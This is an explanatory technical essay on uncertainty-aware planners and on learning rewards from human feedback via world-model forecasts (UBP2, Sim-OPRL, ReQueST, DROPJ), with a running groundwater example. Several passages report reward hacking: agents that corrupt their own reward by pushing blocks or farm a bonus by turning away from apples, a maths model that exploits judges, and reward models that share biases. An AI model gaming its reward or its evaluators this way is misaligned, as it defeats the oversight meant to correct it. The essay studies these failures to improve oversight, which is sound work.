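At each forecast step, $\mu_r$ is the reward models' average, $\sigma_r$ is their disagreement, and $\sigma_d$ is the world models' disagreement about the next state. After the last step, $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the average and the disagreement of several estimates of long-run value. Each kind of disagreement has its own weight.

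All three weights are positive, so uncertainty raises a plan's score, whereas a cautious planner would lower the score. In the three-year groundwater example, with the standard deviation as the measure of disagreement, $\lambda_r = 1$ and the other two weights at zero, "pump more" gets 40 + 20 = 60 points and beats "pump as now", which gets 30. A cautious planner with the same weight would give "pump more" 40 − 20 = 20 points and reject it.

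UBP2 adds up reward disagreement step by step, so opposite disagreements at different steps cannot cancel. But it separates uncertainty about values from uncertainty about forecasts only up to the horizon. Nabail and colleagues assume that $\sigma_q$ reflects both kinds of uncertainty about everything after the horizon, so a high $\sigma_q$ could come from either or both.

Whereas MOPO subtracts enough for uncertainty that a plan's score never exceeds its true return, UBP2 aims to add enough that the score never falls below it, apart from errors in the long-run estimates. The highest-scoring plan is then either as good as it looks or a source of new data about where the models are wrong. Nabail and colleagues prove that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero under assumptions including that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that errors in the long-run estimates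 shrink too. They acknowledge that the working system's neural networks may not be that well calibrated.

In UBP2, the person compares pairs of ten-step stretches from the robot's past episodes. To choose the pairs, UBP2 computes each reward model's probability that the person will prefer the first stretch, then ranks the pairs by the average of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. With five reward models, each certain of its prediction, a 4–1 split in favour of the first stretch would score 1.2, a 3–2 split 1.09 and a unanimous vote 1. The rule therefore favours pairs for which most, but not all, of the reward models predict that the person will prefer the first stretch.

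### What each kind of uncertainty contributed

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like open doors and press buttons. The system could ask for between 500 and 10,000 comparisons, depending on the task. Its success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% and 60.8% for two earlier methods without a world model. This average favors methods that learn quickly, so it is a weaker measure of how well the robot performed at the end of training.

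The researchers also removed parts of the system:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| No bonus for reward disagreement | 75.5% |
| No bonus for disagreement about long-run value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for forecast uncertainty | 69.8% |
| No special rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

The bonus for reward disagreement, the one closest to value disagreement, made almost no difference. Average success with and without it differed by 0.6 points, which means little when standard errors on single tasks were often above 10 points. On the door-opening task, success was higher without it (84.5% against 70.7%). Reward disagreement is also part of the rule for choosing questions, and removing that rule lowered success by 6.8 points, so it may have been more useful for choosing questions than for choosing actions.

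Nabail and colleagues then turned the bonuses into penalties when they evaluated the robot. Its success rate fell from 86.2% to 51.0% on pressing a coffee machine's button, from 77.7% to 30.8% on opening a drawer, and from 36.4% to 6.4% on sweeping an object into a hole, but only from 89.5% to 85.9% on turning a tap. They suggest that the uncertainty in UBP2 is useful for guiding exploration but is a poor measure of risk.

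This is weaker evidence against caution than it looks. The normal evaluation uses a learned policy, while the cautious one used the planner, so the sign was not the only difference. The test also reversed all three terms together, with weights tuned for exploring. It does show that reversing the signs of an exploring agent's terms is a bad way to build a cautious agent, but it doesn't show what a penalty on reward disagreement alone would do.

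### How Sim-OPRL chooses its questions

Like MOPO, Sim-OPRL learns offline, from recordings of past behaviour. The recordings contain no rewards, but a person can answer questions. Pace and colleagues have medical treatment in mind as one use. The method works as follows:

1. Train five world models on different resamples of the recordings. The forecast uncertainty $u_T$ is the largest difference between any two of their predictions, multiplied by the highest possible reward to convert it into points.
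2. Train five reward models on the answers so far.
3. For each reward model $R_i$, find the policy that does best under $R_i - \lambda_T u_T$.
4. Forecast ten trajectories for each of these policies, and find the pair of trajectories from different policies on which the reward models disagree most about which one the person would prefer.
5. Ask the person about that pair, add the answer to the data, and return to step 2.

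When the questions run out, the agent adopts the policy with the highest forecast total of

$$\hat R - \lambda_R\, u_R - \lambda_T\, u_T$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward models' average and $u_R$ is the largest difference between any two of them. This is the plan score with a separate penalty for each kind of uncertainty, although it measures reward disagreement at each step and not on the totals.

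In the groundwater example, the best plan under the supply model is "pump more", which scores 60 points against 30 for "pump as now". The best plan under the aquifer model is "pump as now", which scores 30 against 20 for "pump more". Sim-OPRL would ask the townspeople to compare the three-year forecasts for these two plans, which is the question the manager most needs answered. The two models predict opposite answers, each with near certainty. Sim-OPRL would not ask about an outcome that none of the value models' best plans leads to, however much the models disagreed about it.

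An earlier method, OPRL, uses questions about pairs of recorded trajectories. The town's recordings contain only normal water tables, so both value models would predict the same answer to every such question.

### The guarantee and the number of answers

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

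$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o} \log\frac{H \mathcal N_T}{\delta}} + 2\kappa \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p} \log\frac{\mathcal N_R}{\delta}}$$

The part with $N_o$, the number of recorded steps, comes from errors in the world model. $C_T$ is large if the recordings poorly cover the best policy's path. The part with $N_p$, the number of answers, comes from errors in the reward model. $\mathcal N_T$ and $\mathcal N_R$ measure how many different world models and reward models the agent can represent, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants. The proof assumes that the agent can represent the true reward function.

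For OPRL, the term with $N_p$ has an extra factor that can be very large if the recordings are unlike the best policy's behaviour. Sim-OPRL removes this factor by asking about forecasts of policies that might be best.

More answers reduce only the part of the limit that comes from the reward model. If the world model accounts for a loss of $\epsilon_T$ and the agent is to lose at most $\epsilon$ in total, the number of answers needed grows as $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. For example, if the agent is to lose at most 20 points, it needs four times as many answers when its world model accounts for a loss of 15 points as when it accounts for a loss of 10.

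The factor $\kappa$ makes the guarantee loose when rewards can be large. It is about 5 if total rewards can differ by at most one point and about 150 if they can differ by five. This is because almost everybody prefers the same outcome when it is far better than the other, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

In practice the method needed far fewer answers than the guarantee implies. The table gives the average number of answers needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for an agent that can act in the real environment and ask about what happened.

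| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, most disputed pairs | Sim-OPRL | Acting and asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running cheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The researchers designed the five-state problem to favour questions about forecasts. Every recording passes through a bad state, so comparing two recordings reveals little about how bad it is. The sepsis task is more convincing. It simulates how patients' vital signs respond to three treatments, and the reward depends only on whether the patient survives. On the cheetah task, Sim-OPRL's advantage took a while to appear. After 30 answers, Sim-OPRL had reached 49 points and OPRL 47, a difference well within the margin of error.

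### When to add uncertainty and when to subtract it

The two systems use three combinations of purpose and sign:

| What the agent is doing | Reward disagreement | Forecast uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| UBP2, gathering experience | adds | adds |
| Sim-OPRL, choosing a question | seeks | subtracts |
| Sim-OPRL, choosing its final policy | subtracts | subtracts |

Uncertainty is worth seeking if the next step can reduce it. UBP2 carries out its plans, so it soon observes the outcomes it was uncertain about. Sim-OPRL can only ask a person questions, and the answers reduce uncertainty about rewards but don't improve the forecasts. In the setting shown in the last column of the previous table, where the agent can act, Pace and colleagues added forecast uncertainty instead of subtracting it.

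The manager usually learns little from an answer about an impossible outcome. Suppose a bad forecast shows the town pumping heavily for three years and ending with a full aquifer. The townspeople would sincerely approve, but their approval would not help the manager choose between the supply model and the aquifer model. A question about an impossibly low water table could still distinguish them, because there are only two models and they differ in one respect. With flexible reward models, however, an answer about an impossible outcome may hardly change the scores for outcomes that a plan can really produce.

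Pace and colleagues tested the mixed signs on the five-state problem. The agent did worse when it ignored forecast uncertainty while choosing questions, when it asked about any two of its candidate policies instead of the most disputed pair, and when the final policy had no penalties. The last comparison removed both penalties together, so this experiment, like the reversed signs in UBP2, does not isolate the effect of penalising value disagreement.

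When an agent's actions have real consequences, whether it learns by acting or by asking matters more than how many questions it asks. UBP2 carries out plans partly because its reward models disagree about whether they are good. That is harmless in a simulator, but a town should not drain its aquifer to find out whether residents object. Sim-OPRL gets the same kind of information by asking about forecast outcomes, without carrying out the plan.

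Both systems can count meaningless differences as reward disagreement, because their reward models are trained on comparisons and so can differ by an arbitrary constant at every step. Pace and colleagues handle this in their proof by measuring every policy against a reference set of trajectories. The working version of their final policy omits the reference, so $u_R$ can include these differences. Their rule for choosing questions avoids the problem because it compares predicted answers, where the constants cancel.

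### Setting the penalty weight

UBP2 adjusts its weights during training by comparing the uncertainty of the actions its current policy would take with the uncertainty of those a lagging copy of the policy would take. It raises the weights when the current actions are less uncertain and lowers them when they are more uncertain. This keeps the robot exploring, but the rule ignores how harmful a mistake would be, so a cautious planner cannot use it.

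Pace and colleagues set their weights by hand, using $\lambda_T = 0.5$ and $\lambda_R = 0.1$ for two small problems and 1 for both weights in the sepsis task. Each weight multiplies the largest gap between any two of five models. For normally distributed scores, that gap averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to roughly 0.23 in a formula that uses the standard deviation. An agent that cannot try out its policy has no direct way to find a better weight.

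*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* gives the most detailed measurements of the weight's effect. The planner has one reward measure, the distance to a goal, and forecasts each plan four times with parts of the world model randomly switched off. Its disagreement is the spread of the four final states, so it measures forecast uncertainty. The table shows success rates over 5,000 episodes for each setting. A negative $\lambda$ means that the planner adds the disagreement to the score.

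| Task | $\lambda = -10$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 63.9% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 31.6% | 86.2% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| Handling a cube | 64.2% | 67.6% | 68.7% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 72.4% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 81.5% |

The best setting in the table is different for every task. Penalizing disagreement improved results by at most 3.3 points, while the strongest penalty lowered the two-room result by 13.4 points. Adding disagreement worsened results on every task. The world model was fixed during these tests, so choosing an uncertain plan added risk without improving the model.

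In another experiment, the researchers removed one corner of the two rooms from the training data and set goals there. Penalising disagreement raised success by 20 points for one trained model and lowered it by 4 for another. Avoiding uncertainty cannot solve this task, because the agent has to enter the region it knows least. Updating the world model as the agent moved helped more reliably, raising success from 37.2% to 56.0% in one case.

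The weight should also depend on how much the scores differ between plans, because only those differences affect the choice. In a second planner, TD-MPC2, the values of the candidate plans were about 90 times as large as the differences among them, so a penalty sized to the values would make disagreement count about 90 times too much. The groundwater manager could make the same mistake. Adding 900 points to every total changes neither the ranking of the two plans nor the disagreement about them, but it would make a weight set in proportion to the average score about 27 times as large.

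The researchers therefore scaled the weight to the spread of the candidates' values. TD-MPC2 kept 99.2% of its return with a penalty of 0.3 on this scale and 96.5% with a penalty of 1, but only 32.9% and 5.9% with bonuses of the same sizes. Each setting covered a different subset of 19 tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide. The spread also shrank about 70-fold during six rounds of search, as the planner converged on similar plans. If the agent rescales the weight in every round, the penalty for a given amount of disagreement shrinks as the search goes on.

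When the value models share a common scale, their spread is already in points, so $\lambda = 0.5$ means the same thing in every round and for every plan. Forecast uncertainty often comes as a variance in a world model's internal state, in which case its weight has to convert units as well as set the level of caution. This is a good reason to give the two terms separate weights. With the second, faster-refilling forecast included, "pump more" averages 45 points, with 15.8 points of value disagreement (one standard deviation) and 5 of forecast uncertainty. The manager would switch to "pump as now" at a weight of 0.95 if penalising only value disagreement, or at a weight of 3 if penalising only forecast uncertainty.

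### Best-case and worst-case scores over world models

An agent can score a plan by the best, median or worst of its forecast returns instead of subtracting a penalty. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* compares these choices for a planner with five world models and one reward model. If the five world models' predicted returns are normally distributed, the highest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is the same distance below it. Using the best return therefore resembles a $\lambda$ of −1.16, the median a $\lambda$ of 0 and the worst a $\lambda$ of 1.16.

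The planner normally uses the best case to choose actions while it explores, and the median to train its estimates of long-run value. This worked badly for a simulated four-legged robot whose episodes end early if it becomes unstable. Choosing by the best case favours a plan that scores well under a single world model, and a small error in that model is enough to end the episode. The robot did much better when the planner chose actions by the median and trained its value estimates on the worst case. The researchers show this result only as learning curves.

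Caution seems to matter more in estimating values than in choosing actions. In a test on what appears to be the two-legged walker, the full system scored 5,546. Choosing actions less optimistically reduced the score to 5,238, while making the value targets less conservative reduced it to 3,567. With a single world model, the score was 1,998. Over-optimism in a value estimate carries into later estimates, whereas taking an over-optimistic action produces an observation that can correct the model.

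An agent with several value models as well as several world models has to choose a rule for each kind. In theory, Sim-OPRL's final policy takes the most cautious option, maximising the worst total over every combination of reward model and world model. The two penalties are a practical substitute for this. In the groundwater example, the lower of the two value models' totals for "pump more" is 20 under the original forecast and 40 under the one with faster refilling, while "pump as now" gets 30. A manager who takes the worst case over value models will pump more under the best case over world models, be indifferent under the average, and pump as now under the worst case.

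The order of the two steps can also matter. In the canal example, taking the lower value-model score within each forecast and then averaging over the world models gives 0, while averaging first gives 0.5. The manager should take the lower score first, because the two forecasts contradict each other.

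## ReQueST: searching forecasts for disagreement and asking a person

In Sim-OPRL, people judge only forecasts of policies that might turn out best. ReQueST, an older system that Reddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their trolley example, searches more widely. An optimiser searches the world model for behaviour on which several reward models disagree, and a person labels that behaviour before the agent acts.

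### How ReQueST builds a question

ReQueST starts with a world model, usually learned from recordings of past behaviour, and a few demonstrations that the person has labelled. It then trains four reward models, which are neural networks that each estimate how likely a step is to be good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed reward. In a navigation task, for instance, a good step is worth 1 point, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. The networks learn from the same labels and differ only in their random seeds.

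The disagreement about a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$J_{\text{dis}}(\tau) = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_T}{T}, \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{k,t}\ \|\ \bar q_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the number of reward models, and $d_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$. Model $k$ assigns probabilities $q_{k,t}$ to the three classes at that step, and $\bar q_t$ is the average of these probabilities over the models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

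If two of the four models are certain that a step is good and the other two are certain that it is unsafe, the disagreement is 0.69. If all four give "good" and "unsafe" 50% each, the disagreement is zero, because the models are unsure but agree. The formula does not account for how much the rewards differ. A split between "good" and "neutral" also gives 0.69, although their rewards differ by only 1 point, while those for "good" and "unsafe" differ by 11. A plan check would use the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 for the split between "good" and "neutral" and 5.5 for the split between "good" and "unsafe".

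ReQueST also builds three other kinds of trajectory. The first maximises predicted reward, to reveal behaviour that the reward models overrate. The second minimises predicted reward, to supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which would otherwise be rare in the data. The third differs as much as possible from everything the person has already labelled, which helps early on, when the disagreement measure is still unreliable.

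For each aim $J$, the optimiser looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model. This $\lambda$ is a realism weight and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in the plan score. Suppose one trajectory has a disagreement of 0.6 and a log-probability of −10, and another has 0.3 and −2. The optimiser picks the first, less realistic one if $\lambda$ is below 0.0375, and the second if it is above.

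At $\lambda = 0$, the optimiser can choose every state freely, even if no action leads from one to the next. At $\lambda = \infty$, it chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the world model predicts the later states, as in an ordinary forecast.

The person labels every step of the four trajectories, the reward models train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The finished agent plans with the average of the reward models' outputs, with no penalty for disagreement. ReQueST relies on the person's labels to remove the important disagreements before the agent acts, and does not check each plan afterwards.

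### Two tests with simulated users

In all the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a program that knew the true rewards took the person's place. In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner during the test, when it has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

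Two comparison agents could ask only about what they had done in training. One followed its current reward model, and the other moved at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents trained this way failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Its success rate at reaching the goal mostly varied between about 60% and 80%, according to a plot in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

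The researchers chose the two starting corners to make the test very different from training. When the agents started where they had in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison agents, and sometimes worse. The researchers wrote the navigation world model by hand, so this experiment involved no errors from a learned model.

The second task was a car-racing game in which the agent sees only images and learns its world model from recordings. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700 points, while the comparison agents stayed below 1,000. The trajectories with the most disagreement showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. One would expect disagreement at the edge about what counts as off the road. The car may slow down because disagreement is averaged over steps, and a slow car spends more of the trajectory at the disputed spot.

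Reddy and colleagues also removed each of the four search aims in turn. In navigation, performance fell only when they removed the search for disagreement. In racing, removing the search for low predicted reward reduced performance most, because unsafe driving was rare in the other data. They suggest searching for disagreement helps most where the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

### When an impossible trajectory makes a useful question

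The best realism weight $\lambda$ also differed between the tasks. Free search ($\lambda = 0$) was essential in navigation, while strictly feasible forecasts ($\lambda = \infty$) worked best in racing.

Each navigation question was a single step from the training start to any point in the square. The real agent moves at most 0.01 per step and needs more than 140 steps to cross the square diagonally, so a feasible one-step question could never reach the trap. The researchers tested only the two extreme weights and expected free search to do better. A feasible 200-step forecast could also have reached the trap, so the result shows that a question has to reach the disputed states, but not that its trajectory has to be infeasible.

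The impossible jump across the square ended at a real place. The simulated user labelled only that place, so the label was correct, and it was useful because the agent later started nearby. In racing, free search could alter the images. Even with a large finite realism weight, it produced trajectories that made no sense to a viewer, so the researchers had to start each one from a real image and restrict how it could continue. Reward models can disagree strongly about an image that resembles no real road, because their training labels don't cover such images. Resolving that disagreement would take the person's time without improving the agent's driving.

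The groundwater manager could reasonably ask the townspeople about a water table ten metres lower than today's without showing how it got there, because several years of heavy pumping might lower it that far.

A plan check is different because it has to follow a particular plan from the present state, so its forecast should always be as realistic as the world model allows. If an optimiser could alter the states freely, it would probably find disagreement for any plan, and the measured disagreement would no longer help the manager choose between plans.

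### Real people in a three-dimensional world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent sees a simulated arena in first person and has to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, it can corrupt its own reward by pushing two blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward it receives.

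Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to stay safe. Their 15,000 short recordings trained the world model. One contractor then spent 10 hours drawing a curve under each forecast video to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 videos came from random actions, and the other 200 were forecasts that the reward model rated especially high or low.

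Rahtz and colleagues left out the search for disagreement and used a single reward model at a time. Their results are therefore evidence that people can teach an agent through forecasts, but they did not test whether disagreement is a good way to choose questions.

In the arena with edges, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with three for the ordinary agent and one for an agent that moved at random. In the arena with blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push the blocks and hardly did the task. Only ReQueST could do the task.

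The researchers then repeated the whole procedure, training the world model only on recordings without safety violations such as falls. The finished agents were about as safe as before. This was partly because the researchers had told the contractor to give the lowest mark as soon as the agent came close to an edge or a block, so the forecasts only had to show the approach to danger. The researchers point out that this may not work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because there is almost no intermediate state between holding the cup safely and dropping it.

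The curves also worked much better than the three labels of the original ReQueST. With those labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random forecasts showed the agent eating an apple, so there were very few examples of a "good" step.

### What people can judge from a flawed forecast

In the forecasts of Rahtz and colleagues, apples faded in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues instructed the contractor to mark a video 0 if it was too blurry to follow. But 0 was also the mark for a safe view with no apples, so the reward model could not learn to distinguish the two. Several value models trained on such marks would probably all rate blurry forecasts as neutral, and so would agree about forecasts that nobody had been able to judge. A separate "can't tell" answer would avoid this, and the agent could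 treat any plan with many such answers as unchecked.

A simulated user hides this problem. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, argue that a program cannot properly replace a person here, because the true reward function applies to the real game, not to the images a world model produces. They therefore tested their method, DROPJ, with real users on car racing.

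Kazantzidis and colleagues also object that ReQueST keeps a person waiting while the optimiser builds each new round of trajectories. In DROPJ, the person instead drives inside the world model for a few minutes and crashes on purpose. Later the person compares pairs of clips and says whether either is unsafe. A preference based on safety counts for more in training than one based on, say, speed. They report that producing clips this way took much less computing time than other methods, and that the safety reasons could make the agent considerably safer. DROPJ relies on the person's idea of what might go wrong instead of searching for disagreement, so it can miss dangers the person does not think of.

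Even a clear video can show the wrong outcome, such as a robot succeeding at a task that it would really fail. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) uses the term "outcome preservation" for whether a forecast ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would. A person with no real attempt to compare it with has to judge from experience whether the ending is believable.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared people's verdicts on forecasts with real outcomes. A video model forecast how eight versions of a robot's control program would perform in 80 situations each, and people marked every eight-second video as a success or a failure. The forecasts ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. In some videos, objects appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something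 else.

If the same holds for a plan check, people's verdicts on forecasts are more reliable for comparing plans than for deciding whether one plan meets a fixed threshold. An error that affects all the forecasts equally leaves the ranking unchanged but can move every plan across the threshold.

The same forecasts also revealed some dangers. In them, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors on the keyboard. The researchers saw the same behaviour when they set up these scenes with real props. They give examples but no rate, so it isn't clear how often the forecasts missed dangers or showed ones that weren't real.

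### Errors that all the value models share

The main objection to any disagreement check is that value models can agree because they share a mistake. It applies to ReQueST too, because its four reward models all learn from the same labels and may generalize in the same way where labels are missing.

Afrin and Shihab show how little disagreement may reveal about the size of an error. Suppose each of $J$ value models makes an error $c$ that all of them share plus an independent error $u$ of its own. Then

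$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

where $D$ is the variance of the models' scores for one outcome. With four models, a shared variance of 1 and a separate variance of 0.2 give an average error with a variance of 1.05 and a disagreement of 0.15. A shared variance of 0.05 and a separate variance of 4 also give 1.05, but the disagreement is 3. The average score is equally unreliable in both cases, although the measured disagreement differs by a factor of 20.

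Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from language models. Besides the shift to lists, Eisenstein and colleagues found four more habits in 2023 that every reward model in an ensemble favoured. Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied more from the source text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

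Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Training moves the outputs into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. A planner that searches for high-scoring forecasts can reach that region too.

The ensembles still helped. On one summarisation task, a single reward model chose summaries that beat the untuned model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separately pretrained members reached 90%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the benefit mathematically. Gains carry over better to the true reward when the reward used in training is closer to it, and averaging several reward models can bring it closer.

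These were small models by today's standards, but more recent work has found the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems while several other models judged its answers. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the judges' scores kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. Training against a single judge had failed in the same way.

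*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this happens when a single model is the judge. Each judge tested overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often a whole panel is wrong together. On 1,000 items, nine judges were all right 290 times and all wrong 51 times, though they could have given different wrong answers if an item had several. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong less than once. Those 51 items are 15% of the 341 on which the judges were all right or all wrong, so a person who checked ten of the 341 at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that all nine got wrong.

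Choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the same provider. The correlation between a frontier judge and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time. An agent may therefore be better off using some weaker but different value models to detect disagreement, and relying on the best ones for the score.

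Shared errors also make disagreement less useful for choosing questions. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that questions chosen by ensemble disagreement improved language reward models no more than questions chosen at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the members shared a pretrained model. The small networks in ReQueST and Sim-OPRL shared no pretraining, which may be why searching for disagreement worked better there.

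### Showing people the best-rated forecasts

ReQueST partly answers this objection because it also shows people the forecasts with the highest predicted reward, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. If all the reward models overrate some behaviour, the optimiser is likely to find it, and a person can mark it down. That label provides the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab prove is necessary to detect a shared error.

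In the navigation task, for example, the first demonstrations ran up and to the right through neutral ground to the goal, so the reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be even better. The first trajectories it rated best therefore ended in the far corner, beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and later top-rated trajectories ended at the goal. Over the whole experiment, the reward model became much less likely to rate neutral or unsafe places as good.

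However, removing the search for high predicted reward did not reduce performance in that task, probably because the other searches also reached the corners. Rahtz and colleagues used the best-rated and worst-rated forecasts for their second round of feedback but did not test how much these contributed. The argument for this part of ReQueST is therefore stronger than the direct evidence for it.

The search also covers only the learned reward models. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus to encourage their agent to eat the apples it approached. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for the best-rated forecasts left out the bonus, so it could not have exposed this trick. The optimiser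 should search with the exact score that the agent will use.

Another weakness is that the optimiser looks for the best forecasts from the starting points available in training, but the agent may later start somewhere else. Rahtz and colleagues found that the forecasts people had marked did not necessarily cover the states the agent later visited. An agent that runs a plan check can reduce this problem by showing people the forecast for the plan it is about to carry out, even when the value models agree. This adds one question per decision, which is practical for a town setting its pumping for the next three years but not for a robot that replans every second.

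The person also has to be able to see the problem in the forecast. In the coastal town, both value models ignore salt. If the world model predicts the saltiness of the wells, the townspeople will see salt water in the third year and reject the plan, although the measured disagreement is zero. If the world model leaves salt out, they will see only that there is plenty of water and approve the plan. Their approval then becomes training data that makes both value models more confident in the plan.

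Some outcomes are too complicated for people to judge even from a perfect forecast. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of running a public transport system and planning a long course of drug treatment. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour, such as recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on simpler evaluations help people make harder ones.
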